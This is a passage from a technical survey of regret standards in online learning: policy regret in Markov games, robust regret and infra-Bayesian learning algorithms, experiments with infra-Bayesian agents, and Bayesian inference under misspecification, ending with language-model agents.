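The third method covers opponents that react more strongly. It treats the last $M$ rounds as the state of a larger game and optimizes how often each combination of state and actions occurs, which again makes the problem linear. The players may react to those $M$ rounds in any way, as long as they play every action with some minimum probability, as a version of tit-for-tat with occasional random mistakes does. The opponents must also change their strategies slowly. The regret per round is at most $\varepsilon$ once $T$ is of order $\Delta/\varepsilon^4$, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the strategies of the opponents and the comparator. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 rounds if $\Delta=1$ and $10^8$ rounds if $\Delta$ grows as $\sqrt T$.

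Liu and colleagues tested the second method on the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each earn 1 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, but hunting stag is better only if the other player hunts stag with probability above 2/3. Players without memory who take small gradient steps reach the stag equilibrium only if their initial probabilities of hunting stag sum to more than 4/3. This happens for 2/9 of all starting points, so their average payoff would be about 0.61.

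The experiment consisted of 10,000 runs of 100,000 steps each, starting from random strategies, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a memory of one, two or three rounds. Liu and colleagues report that minimizing local regret led the players to the stag equilibrium more often. They attribute this to the larger set of equilibria available to players with memory. The experiment doesn't test the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is harder to achieve because no player would want to cooperate in a single round.

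### Games with changing states

In a Markov game, the players' actions also change a state, such as the positions of cars on a road. The learner plays many episodes, following a policy in each that specifies what to do in every situation. Policy regret compares the learner's total payoff with what it would have received from the best fixed policy, given how the adversary would have responded to that policy.

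The trap based on the learner's first action also works here, as *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows with an adversary that responds only to the first episode's policy. Low policy regret therefore again requires limits on the adversary's memory.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies the harder case in which the learner sees only part of the state, like a self-driving car among human drivers who adapt to it. The adversary responds to the learner's last $m$ policies according to a fixed rule. Two further assumptions make learning possible. First, small changes in the learner's policy, as the adversary sees it, cause only small changes in the response. Second, the learner's observations over a few consecutive steps are informative enough to distinguish different ways the world might work.

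The learner keeps a set of models that fit its data well, covering both the world and the adversary's reactions. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff under the most favourable model in the set.
2. It plays that policy for $m-1$ episodes and ignores the results, because the adversary is still reacting to earlier policies.
3. It continues with the policy and collects data for at most 2 episodes the first time, 4 the second, 8 the third and so on. If the data contradict the model it relied on, it stops early.

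Stopping early is necessary because the learner deliberately relies on optimistic models. Without this test, it could follow a policy based on a false model for a constant fraction of the game.

For a fixed problem, the resulting policy regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. This is better than the $T^{2/3}$ that is unavoidable under bandit feedback against an adversary with memory 1. That lower bound relies on losses that drift over time, whereas Arora's adversary always follows the same rule. What the learner finds out about the rule therefore remains valid, and the learner needs to change policies only rarely.

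The regret also grows with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ measures how many policies the learner may have to try before it can predict the results of all the others. In a game with 10 steps per episode, 10 states, and two actions and five possible observations for each player, Arora's bound on $d$ is about 2.5 million if two consecutive observations are enough to distinguish the models. Ignoring the other factors, reducing regret to a tenth of the maximum payoff would take about $2.5\times10^8$ episodes.

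Arora proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$ by embedding an ordinary bandit problem in the game. The learner's first action selects one of $d$ options, one of which is slightly better than the rest. The adversary has only one action, so it cannot react to the learner. The bound therefore captures the regret due to exploration, but not how much regret an adversary's memory must add.

The upper bound also requires the learner's set of models to include the true world and the adversary's true reaction rule.

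## Regret for models that describe only part of the environment

The learners of Ryabko and Hutter and of Arora both need the true environment to be among their hypotheses. Nobody can completely describe a city's traffic or another player's thinking, but a partial description may well be true. A learner can use hypotheses that restrict what may happen without predicting it exactly. Robust regret measures how far the learner falls short of what the true restrictions guarantee.

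### Hypotheses that only constrain

An urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) recalls Daniel Ellsberg's observation that people value a bet paying \$100 on either colour less with this urn than with one holding 50 balls of each colour. No single probability of red explains this, because the bets on red and black would then be worth \$100 together and could not both be worth less than \$50. A range of probabilities does explain it. If the probability of red can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, someone who assumes the worst case values each bet at \$40.

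Such a range is a simple example of a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. A hypothesis $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to every action $a$. When the learner plays $a$, an adversary picks any distribution in $M(a)$, and the outcome $o is sampled from it. The adversary may pick a different distribution from the set each round and may base its choice on the whole history. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on such hypotheses.

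Let $\ell(a,o)$ be the loss of action $a$ with outcome $o$. The loss that $M$ guarantees for an action, and the best such guarantee, are

$$g_M(a)=\max_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\,\ell(a,o),\qquad g_M^*=\min_a g_M(a).$$

If $M$ is true, the learner's robust regret is

$$R_{\text{rob}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\ell(a_t,o_t)\Bigr]-T\,g_M^*.$$

The comparator knows the true credal sets but not what the adversary will pick from them, and its loss is taken to be the largest that the sets allow. By contrast, the comparators for external, internal and swap regret benefit from the losses that actually occurred, and the comparator for policy regret benefits from how the environment would have reacted.

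Robust regret is therefore the weakest standard of the five. The action with the best guarantee would have lost at most $g_M^*$ per round in expectation, both on the losses that occurred and on those that would have occurred if the learner had played it from the start. Expected external regret and policy regret are thus each at least as large as robust regret. Keeping either one low is enough to keep robust regret low, so the conflict between them doesn't arise here. The impossibility result for policy regret doesn't carry over either, but only because the standard is so weak. In the trap where the learner's first action fixes all later losses, both actions can have loss 1 in any later round. A true hypothesis about single rounds then can't guarantee a loss below 1, so no learner can have positive robust regret.

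### Prudence or a missed opportunity

Suppose the true hypothesis limits the loss of arm A to 0.4 per round and leaves the loss of arm B unrestricted, but B actually loses 0.1 in every round. The lowest loss the learner can guarantee is 0.4 per round, so a learner that always plays A and loses 0.4 each time has robust regret 0. Its external, internal, swap and policy regret over $T$ rounds are all $0.3T$.

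With two arms, this caution is hard to defend. Exp3's regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 167, so it loses at most about 1,167 here, compared with 4,000 for the cautious learner. If B had given a loss of 1 in every round, Exp3 would have lost at most 4,167. A learner can therefore keep its extra loss small if B is bad and still benefit if B is good.

The verdict on always playing A also depends on which other hypotheses the learner considers. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low robust regret for all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the class also contains "B loses at most 0.1", that hypothesis is true too, and always playing A has robust regret $0.3T$ against it. The cautious learner misses the opportunity only if no hypothesis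 in its class describes that opportunity.

Caution makes more sense when there are many arms. Suppose there are a million unrestricted arms besides A, one of which loses 0.1 while the rest lose 1. A learner that searches for 10,000 rounds has a 1 percent chance of finding the good arm, and each failed try loses 0.6 more than A. For sequential problems, Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments in which external regret unavoidably grows exponentially with episode length, a result that does not apply to robust regret.

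### Learning the constraints

The learner has to learn the true credal sets from outcomes that an adversary partly controls. Kosoy's thesis studies this problem for a single repeated decision, under the name imprecise bandits.

One of its examples is a city where one road leads from a residential area to the beach, a second leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Every day the learner sets the lengths of the red and green lights, and its loss is the drivers' total waiting time. A hypothesis consists of two numbers, the expected traffic on the crossing road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. It doesn't restrict how residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

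Algorithms for a fixed random environment don't apply, because the division can change unpredictably. Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits don't apply either. There are infinitely many settings, and a slight change in the lights might send everyone to the cinema, so the losses of similar settings needn't be similar. But the credal set does change regularly with the setting, and Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, needs only that. It repeats three steps:

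1. Among the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, it selects the one with the best guarantee.
2. It plays the action that achieves this guarantee until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set of hypotheses substantially.
3. It discards every hypothesis that conflicts with this average.

The learner selects the hypothesis with the most favourable guarantee, so if its losses stay within that guarantee, it does at least as well as the true hypothesis guarantees. If its losses exceed the guarantee, the outcomes are evidence against the selected hypothesis. The robust regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors and a coefficient that depends on the hypothesis class.

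Part of that coefficient is $1/S$, where $S$ measures the angle at which the constraints cut the set of possible outcomes. If the constraints barely touch the edge of that set, a small error in measuring the average outcome can greatly change what seems possible. Kosoy proves that some dependence on $S$ is unavoidable.

IUCB also requires the constraints to be equations, such as "the expected total is 0.7". Inequalities are much harder to learn. Suppose actions and hypotheses are points on a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius 1, and hypothesis $h$ limits the loss of action $a$ to at most a quarter of the squared distance between $a$ and $h$. The lowest loss that $h$ guarantees is 0, at $a=h$. The adversary can assign a small loss $\varepsilon$ as long as the learner is more than $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ away from the true point, so each try rules out only the hypotheses within about that distance.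 Covering the sphere takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ tries, which is ten billion for $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. If the loss equalled a quarter of the squared distance, the learner would find out its distance to the true point on every try, and could locate the point with $d+1$ suitable tries.

Kosoy's lower bound covers a family of equations that approach inequalities. In $D$ dimensions, the regret can be of order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $T^{0.8}$ for $D=11$ and $T^{0.98}$ for $D=101$.

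The regret of IUCB grows only as $\log T$ when there is a clear gap between hypotheses. A sufficient condition is that the best case for every suboptimal action is worse, by a fixed amount, than the worst case for the optimal action. The result extends to some zero-sum games with unknown payoffs, where the best guarantee is the value of the game, but the coefficients are large. With two actions per player and a gap of 0.1, the bound falls below $\sqrt T$ only after about $5\times10^{11}$ rounds, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

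### A general theory of robust regret

Appel and Kosoy ask which hypothesis classes a learner can handle at all. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for hypotheses that predict exact distributions. The coefficient measures the loss a learner must accept per round to guard against hypotheses that resemble its current beliefs.

In each round the learner has an estimate $\bar M$ that predicts an outcome distribution for every action. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is $D^2(\mu,\nu)=\frac12\sum_o(\sqrt{\mu(o)}-\sqrt{\nu(o)})^2$. At action $a$, the distance from the estimate to a hypothesis $M$ is the distance from $\bar M(a)$ to the nearest distribution in the credal set $M(a)$. This distance is zero whenever $\bar M(a)$ lies in $M(a)$, so it is always zero for an action whose outcomes the hypothesis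 leaves unrestricted.

Let $\bar\ell(a)$ be the loss that the estimate predicts for $a$. The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over actions, and the coefficient is

$$\text{dec}_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\min_p\max_w\sum_M w(M)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[\bar\ell(a)-g_M^*\bigr],$$

where the weights $w(M)\ge0$ add up to at most 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_M w(M)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\bigr]\le\varepsilon^2.$$

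A hypothesis that differs from the estimate on the actions the learner plays can therefore have only a small weight. For example, a hypothesis at a squared distance of $2\varepsilon^2$ has a weight of at most 1/2. The learner can keep the coefficient low by playing actions that are good under a hypothesis or that would show it to be false.

Suppose each arm loses either 0 or 1, and the class has two hypotheses, "A loses at most 0.4 on average" and "B loses at most 0.1 on average". The estimated average loss is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. If the learner never plays B, it can't distinguish the second hypothesis from the estimate, and the coefficient is 0.3. If it plays B with probability $q$, the second hypothesis's expected squared distance from the estimate is about $0.106q$. For $\varepsilon=0.03$, the best choice is $q\approx0.16$, which limits that hypothesis to a weight of 0.053. The coefficient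 is then about 0.032, half from the extra loss from playing B and half from the remaining risk that B is better than estimated.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm makes this choice every round and discards hypotheses whose accumulated distance from the estimates becomes too large. If $\text{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the largest coefficient for any estimate, its robust regret satisfies

$$R_{\text{rob}}\le 2T\,\text{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

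Here $\beta$ bounds the estimates' total squared distance from the true hypothesis and $\alpha$ bounds their total optimism. Each bound may fail with probability $\delta$. Optimism has its own term because an estimate can satisfy a true constraint and still be too favourable. If an arm always loses 0.2 and the true hypothesis limits its loss to 0.3, a prediction of 0.1 has distance zero but is too low by 0.1 every time.

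The estimates come from a simulated prediction market, a design that draws on logical inductors. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction is far from it. Another bettor profits when predictions are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can profit reliably, because if it did, it would eventually hold more than the total wealth. This limits both kinds of error. For a finite class of $K$ hypotheses, $\beta$ is at most $\ln(2K/\delta)$, and $\alpha$ grows as $\sqrt T$.

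The upper and lower bounds show that, when good estimates are possible, a class allows regret of order $T^q$ for some $q<1$ if and only if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$. The bounds don't determine the exact rate, as this table shows for cases where estimation adds negligible regret.

| Coefficient shrinks as | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
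|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | None from this theorem |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

For Kosoy's linear constraints with finitely many outcomes, the theory gives regret of order $\sqrt T$, with a coefficient that grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis class. The coefficient for IUCB grows with the square of that dimension.

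The second application is to robust Markov decision processes, in which the adversary picks every transition between states from a credal set. The learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each complete plan for an episode counts as one action in the general framework. If losses are scaled so that the total loss in an episode is at most about 1, the regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithms, while the best earlier bound was of order $H(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. The new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds about $S^7A$, which is 20 million episodes with 10 states and two actions. At that point, for $H=10$, both bounds are about 0.1 per episode.

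### What a computer can learn efficiently

These results limit the number of rounds but not the computation in each round. For linear constraints, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with robust regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm requires the set of actions and the set of outcomes each to be a ball, and the loss to be linear in both.

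Under the true hypothesis, the expected outcome $m$ of action $x$ satisfies a system of linear equations, so the vector $(1,x,m)$ always lies in the same linear subspace. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that approximates the part of this subspace it has seen. For each action, it subtracts a penalty from the loss of outcomes that lie far from the ellipsoid and takes the largest resulting loss as the action's score. It then plays the action with the lowest score.

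It repeats that action until the average outcome is far enough from the ellipsoid to be informative, then enlarges the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid can be enlarged only about $\log T$ times. An earlier version held each action for a fixed number of rounds, which gave regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, used their notes to find the improvement to order $\sqrt T$.

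Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all distributions over a finite list of outcomes) instead of a ball, if the actions form a general polytope, or if the constraints depend on the action, the outcome and the hypothesis in a slightly more complicated way. In these cases even a learner that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the action with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class where finding that action is easy but learning is still hard. This hardness doesn't matter when there are finitely many actions, because Exp3 has low external regret and therefore low robust regret.

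Kosoy and Pathak present robust bandits as an alternative to agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and competes with the best strategy in a given class. Agnostic learning is often intractable beyond simple problems. Robust bandits have an easier goal, but the hypothesis class must still contain a true hypothesis. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but gives a weaker guarantee.

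### Tests of infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent on these ideas and tested it on small problems (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The numbers below are payoffs.

The agent stores a finite list of ways to evaluate its options and picks the option whose lowest evaluation is highest. Each evaluation combines a probability distribution with a constant. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the value it would have received in them to the constant instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. If the list has only one evaluation, the agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian, and in four two-armed bandits its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

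In the next test, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. If the probabilities are in fact 0.7 and 0.4, the agent has zero robust regret even though its expected payoff is 0.3 per round lower than arm 1's and, like the learner that always plays A, it never switches.

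Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of the allowed range. Such an agent may always play arm 1 and fall short by up to 0.5 per round. These agents are a weak baseline, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

In the **trap bandit**, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for both cases, but it uses an ordinary prior for which arm pays more. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected payoff. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world.

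| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and acts as if it were true, hardly helped when the agent's prior was wrong. The catastrophe rate was 64.5 percent and the median regret was 595.2.

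The infra-Bayesian agent thus avoids the damage from a badly wrong prior, but it has high regret in safe worlds. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which playing the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret each round. If so, a median regret of 39.6 means the agent played the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. It learned which arm gave rewards more often and avoided it, because that arm would be the trap in a risky world.

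If one treats the medians as averages, then when 1 percent of worlds are risky, the Bayesian agent with the 1 percent prior loses about 6.5 per run and the infra-Bayesian agent loses about 39. The infra-Bayesian agent loses less only if more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky.

**Newcomb's problem.** In Newcomb-like problems, outcomes depend on the agent's policy and not only on the action it takes. A transparent box contains \$1, and an opaque box contains \$10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. The agent takes either the opaque box or both. If it takes only the opaque box with probability $p$, a predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ expects that choice with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha$. The agent's expected payoff is therefore

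$$10\,\bigl[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\bigr]+(1-p).$$

This increases with $p$ if $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and decreases if $\alpha$ is below it. At $\alpha=0.9$, always taking one box earns 9 on average and always taking both earns 2. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested.

The better choice here differs under external and policy regret, as it does when deciding whether to cooperate with tit-for-tat. With the predictions held fixed, taking both boxes always earns 1 more than taking one, so an agent that takes one box has external regret of 1 per round. If the predictor reacts to the alternative policy, an agent that takes both boxes has policy regret of 7 per round. The answer under robust regret is the same as under policy regret, provided that the hypotheses assign credal sets to whole policies instead of single actions.

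However, the test provides little evidence about learning or credal sets, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, leaving it nothing to learn and no ambiguity to guard against. Any agent that maximized the formula over $p$ would have done equally well. It is harder to discover from experience that the environment reacts to one's policy. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and coauthors that agents which learn the values of single actions may never reach the best policy in such environments.

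All these problems have finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no states that carry over from one round to the next. Aryal and colleagues describe the agent as a proof of concept and note that its regret still grows linearly. Linear growth is to be expected when the benchmark is the best policy for the actual world. They didn't compare the agent with Exp3 or any other algorithm that has low external regret without a prior. They tested the Bayesian agents with badly wrong priors, but the true environment satisfied the infra-Bayesian agent's constraints in every test.

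## Which standard suits which modelling error

Robust regret is meaningful only if the learner's list of hypotheses contains a true one, but the formulas for external, internal, swap and policy regret don't require such a list. An agent whose model may be wrong can therefore use these four standards to look for errors that its own hypotheses can't reveal, although each standard reveals only some kinds of error.

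### Regret within a class and regret in hindsight

In reinforcement learning, "regret" usually means the learner's expected loss in an environment minus that of the best policy for that environment. A learner has low regret within a class of environments if this difference is small for every member. The comparator is very strong, because it is the best of all policies for the actual environment, but the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the class. Hindsight regret guarantees apply more broadly but use weaker comparators. The guarantee for Hedge, for example, holds for every sequence of losses, but only relative to a fixed list of simple alternatives.

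The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how badly a learner can do when the environment is outside its class. An agent sees a 0 or a 1 every round and chooses between X, which always loses 0, and Y, which always loses 1. Its class consists of all bandits, here meaning environments where the chance of a 1 depends only on the current action. One policy plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X forever at the first deviation. It plays Y twice on average if 0 and 1 are equally likely, and at most 2.2 times on average in any bandit, so its regret within the class is negligible in a long game. But if the observations keep alternating, it loses 1 in every round.

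Enlarging the class of environments doesn't remove the problem. If the class includes every environment with finitely many hidden states, the learner can't fail on the alternating pattern, because some of those environments produce it. But it can still fail on a sequence whose 1s are at the square-free positions (those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1), because every environment in the larger class makes that sequence extremely unlikely.

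These policies are contrived, as the essay admits. A Bayes-optimal agent, which minimizes expected loss under its prior, is a more natural choice, but false promises can mislead it repeatedly. Suppose playing Y instead of X adds 0.1 to the loss, and a bad observation adds another 0.9. Half of the observations are bad whatever the agent does. The observations happen to spell out, in Morse code, a promise of 1,000 rounds of good observations if the agent first plays Y for 100 rounds. When the agent does so and the good observations don't follow, later observations spell out an apology for the lie and the same promise again.

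Whether the agent complies depends on its prior. Suppose it gives each new promise a 10 percent chance of being the first true one, and all its other hypotheses make such messages very unlikely. Complying loses it 10, but the expected benefit is a tenth of 450, or 45. So the agent plays Y until too few rounds remain for a reward, and over a million rounds it loses about 100,000 more than it would have with X. A learner can achieve low regret within the agent's class of hypotheses because none of them involves an irreversible mistake, but the class doesn't include an environment where every promise is false.

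A prior that favours simple hypotheses may avoid this. The essay cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about the Solomonoff prior, which generates hypotheses by running random computer programs. Under the theorem, if every even bit of a sequence is the same, the prior's predictions for the even bits become correct, even if the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The essay leaves open whether this still works when the even bits are random with a fixed bias, and whether an agent that acts on such a prior would learn to ignore the promises.

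Both failures show up as external regret, since always playing X would have lost less on the same observations. Hedge would soon settle on X in both cases. But it would also settle on X if the promises were true, and would then miss the reward, because external regret doesn't count what a longer investment would have brought.

### Four kinds of error

| Error in the model | Standard that reveals it | Comparators | What makes low regret attainable |
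|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions about a world that doesn't react | External regret | Fixed actions, or a fixed list of rules | Enough rounds for the length of the list |
| Errors that correlate with the agent's own choices | Swap regret | Replacement rules for the agent's actions | Few actions, or modest precision |
| Overlooked reactions to the agent | Policy regret | Fixed actions, with reactions replayed | Reactions that fade or allow recovery |
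| Some features right, others left open | Robust regret | The best guarantee under a true hypothesis | A true hypothesis in a learnable class |

In a world that doesn't react, external regret can compare an agent with $K$ rules for choosing actions, including the recommendations of rival models, instead of with fixed actions. Hedge's bound then applies with $K$ in place of the number of actions, and is about 263 for a million rules and 10,000 rounds. External regret doesn't reveal an error that every rule on the list also makes. For example, if the right action alternates and the list contains only constant actions, an agent can be wrong half of the time and have no external regret.

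External regret can fail to detect errors at all when they correlate with the agent's choices, as in the example with four actions over six rounds. Suppose a commuter relies on a model that recommends the car when it snows and the train when it doesn't, but the bus would be better in snow and the bicycle on other days. Swap regret detects this error because her choice of car or train indicates the weather. If she drove every day, swap regret couldn't detect that the better choice depends on the snow, just as it doesn't count the dry days on which the event planner cancels her picnic.

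Overlooked reactions are harder to find because ordinary experimentation can give the wrong answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job who learns by occasionally trying a random action. A single unpredictable theft may go unpunished, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character would never hire a habitual thief. Such experiments measure the effect of a change in one round. External regret counts that effect, whereas policy regret counts the effect of stealing as a habit.

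If employers judge by recent behaviour, the guard can learn their reactions by holding each action for a block of rounds. This doesn't work if the interviewer can read the agent's source code, another possibility the essay raises. An agent that experiments with staying honest for a hundred shifts runs a different program from one that is always honest, and the interviewer may treat the two differently. Policy regret defined over sequences of actions doesn't account for this difference.

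Robust regret suits a model that is true but incomplete. The policy discussed earlier fails on the square-free sequence by playing an action that incurs a loss in every round. Suppose that observing a 1 also incurs a loss. A small class can contain the true hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0. An adversary bound by this hypothesis could show a 1 in two thirds of the rounds. If it shows the square-free sequence instead, only 61 percent of the rounds have a 1, but the policy also incurs the action's loss in every round. If that loss is at least a tenth of the loss from a 1, the square-free sequence causes a greater total loss, so the policy has high robust regret. The learner therefore avoids this failure, even though no hypothesis in its class describes the whole sequence.

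Robust regret can miss mistakes when the agent is lucky. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and its best true hypothesis guarantees a loss of at most 0.5 per round. If conditions elsewhere are good enough that it would lose only 0.2, it can touch the stove every round, adding 0.3 to its loss each time, and still have no robust regret. External regret would count the 0.3, provided touching the stove affects nothing else.

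One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* objects that an average needs a time frame. If the frame is fixed, ever longer runs of good and bad luck would refute every limit. If it may grow with the agent's lifetime, the class could also include the hypothesis that the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, which takes half a lifetime to test. One reply to the essay is that a sensible algorithm would touch the stove only to test a plausible hypothesis under which touching it is useful, and that every learner has to run such tests. That is a reasonable defence of particular algorithms, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee that low robust regret itself provides.

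### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian may object that an agent with a prior should simply maximize expected utility, since what it could have done better in hindsight matters only as evidence, which the posterior already includes. There is a good mathematical case for this view: if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member positive probability, the Bayes-optimal policy has vanishing regret in every environment of the class. For prediction, *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* proves that some Bayesian predictor matches any given predictor on the class up to a term of order $\log n$ after $n$ observations. Someone who expects to do better with another method should therefore look for a better prior.

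Bayesian prediction even has a hindsight guarantee of its own. Let the loss of a forecast be the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. As *Embedded Agency* explains, the total loss then exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $\ln(1/\pi(h))$, where $\pi(h)$ is its prior probability. For a prior of one in a million, that is 13.8 over the entire future, and no hypothesis needs to be true. (Bayes' rule is Hedge with $\eta=1$ for this loss.)

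But this guarantee covers predictions, not decisions. When the model is false, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth as measured by likelihood, as *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains, and these may lead to bad decisions. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days at random, and the only hypotheses are a 5 percent and a 60 percent chance of rain. After 100 days, 30 of them rainy, the data favour 60 percent by more than a million to one. If carrying an umbrella means a loss of 0.5 and getting wet a loss of 1, the Bayesian always carries the umbrella and loses 0.5 per day. She would lose an average of only 0.3 per day by leaving it at home, which is the better choice under the 5 percent hypothesis. Over 1,000 days her external regret is about 200, while Hedge with the same two actions guarantees at most 19.

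The posterior needn't settle down either. Suppose the hypotheses are a one-third and a two-thirds chance of rain, and the weather comes in blocks of 1 rainy day, 2 dry ones, 4 rainy ones and so on. The posterior then swings back and forth forever, and for about the first third of each block it favours the hypothesis that fits that block worse. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a worse case from classification. With infinitely many parameters, there can be so many bad hypotheses that one of them always has most of the posterior probability, though not always the same one. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* points out that this can happen even when the best possible classifier is in the class, if the amount of noise varies between cases. More data don't necessarily help. According to the review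 *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a wrong model is more troublesome than a bad prior in problems with finitely many parameters, because a growing sample reduces the prior's influence.

This reply to the Bayesian has limits. Hindsight standards still require judgement in choosing the comparators, and low regret against bad comparators is worth little. They also offer no help with a decision that can't be repeated. And a Bayesian can check her model and revise it. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* recommends this but describes such checks as non-Bayesian, which partly supports the reply.

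In a world that doesn't react to its actions, an agent can keep most of the benefit of a good model while limiting the harm from a bad one. If it uses Hedge to choose each day between taking the umbrella, leaving it at home and following the Bayesian's recommendation, it loses at most 23 more over 1,000 days than the best of the three.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a different standard for agents whose environment may predict them. Each hypothesis recommends actions and promises a reward. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the promised reward. This standard judges hypotheses by the results of acting on them, so it addresses the weakness that the Morse-code messages exploit. However, it is a long-run requirement and doesn't by itself limit the loss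 over any particular number of rounds. Testing every hypothesis is also dangerous where mistakes are irreversible.

### Meeting several standards at once

Low swap regret ensures low external regret, and low external or policy regret ensures low robust regret. The only possible conflict is between policy regret and external or swap regret, and it can arise only if the world reacts to the learner's actions.

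An agent that doesn't know whether its world reacts to its actions can run a swap-regret algorithm on blocks of rounds. This keeps swap policy regret low if the reactions have bounded memory, and keeps ordinary external and swap regret low if the world doesn't react. The agent learns more slowly as a result.

In the environments that Arora and colleagues constructed, no algorithm can keep both external and policy regret low, and policy regret is the better guide to performance. With constant comparators, its benchmark depends only on the environment, so of two learners in the same environment, the one with less policy regret also has the lower expected loss. The benchmarks for external and swap regret also depend on what the learner did, so less regret of either kind doesn't guarantee a lower expected loss.

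Policy regret and robust regret can coincide. In an example from *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, the opponent responds to every policy in the way that is worst for the learner. Policy regret evaluates each comparator against the opponent's response to it, which here is the worst case, so it equals the learner's shortfall from the best result it could have guaranteed.

### Language agents that learn from feedback

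Two papers from 2026 apply policy regret to agents built on language models, whose earlier actions change the conditions for later ones. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) considers a coding agent that works through a series of tasks in the same workspace. Before each task, a selector picks a configuration (a prompt and a set of model parameters). The comparator is the best single configuration, used from the first task and working with the code the agent would have written under it.

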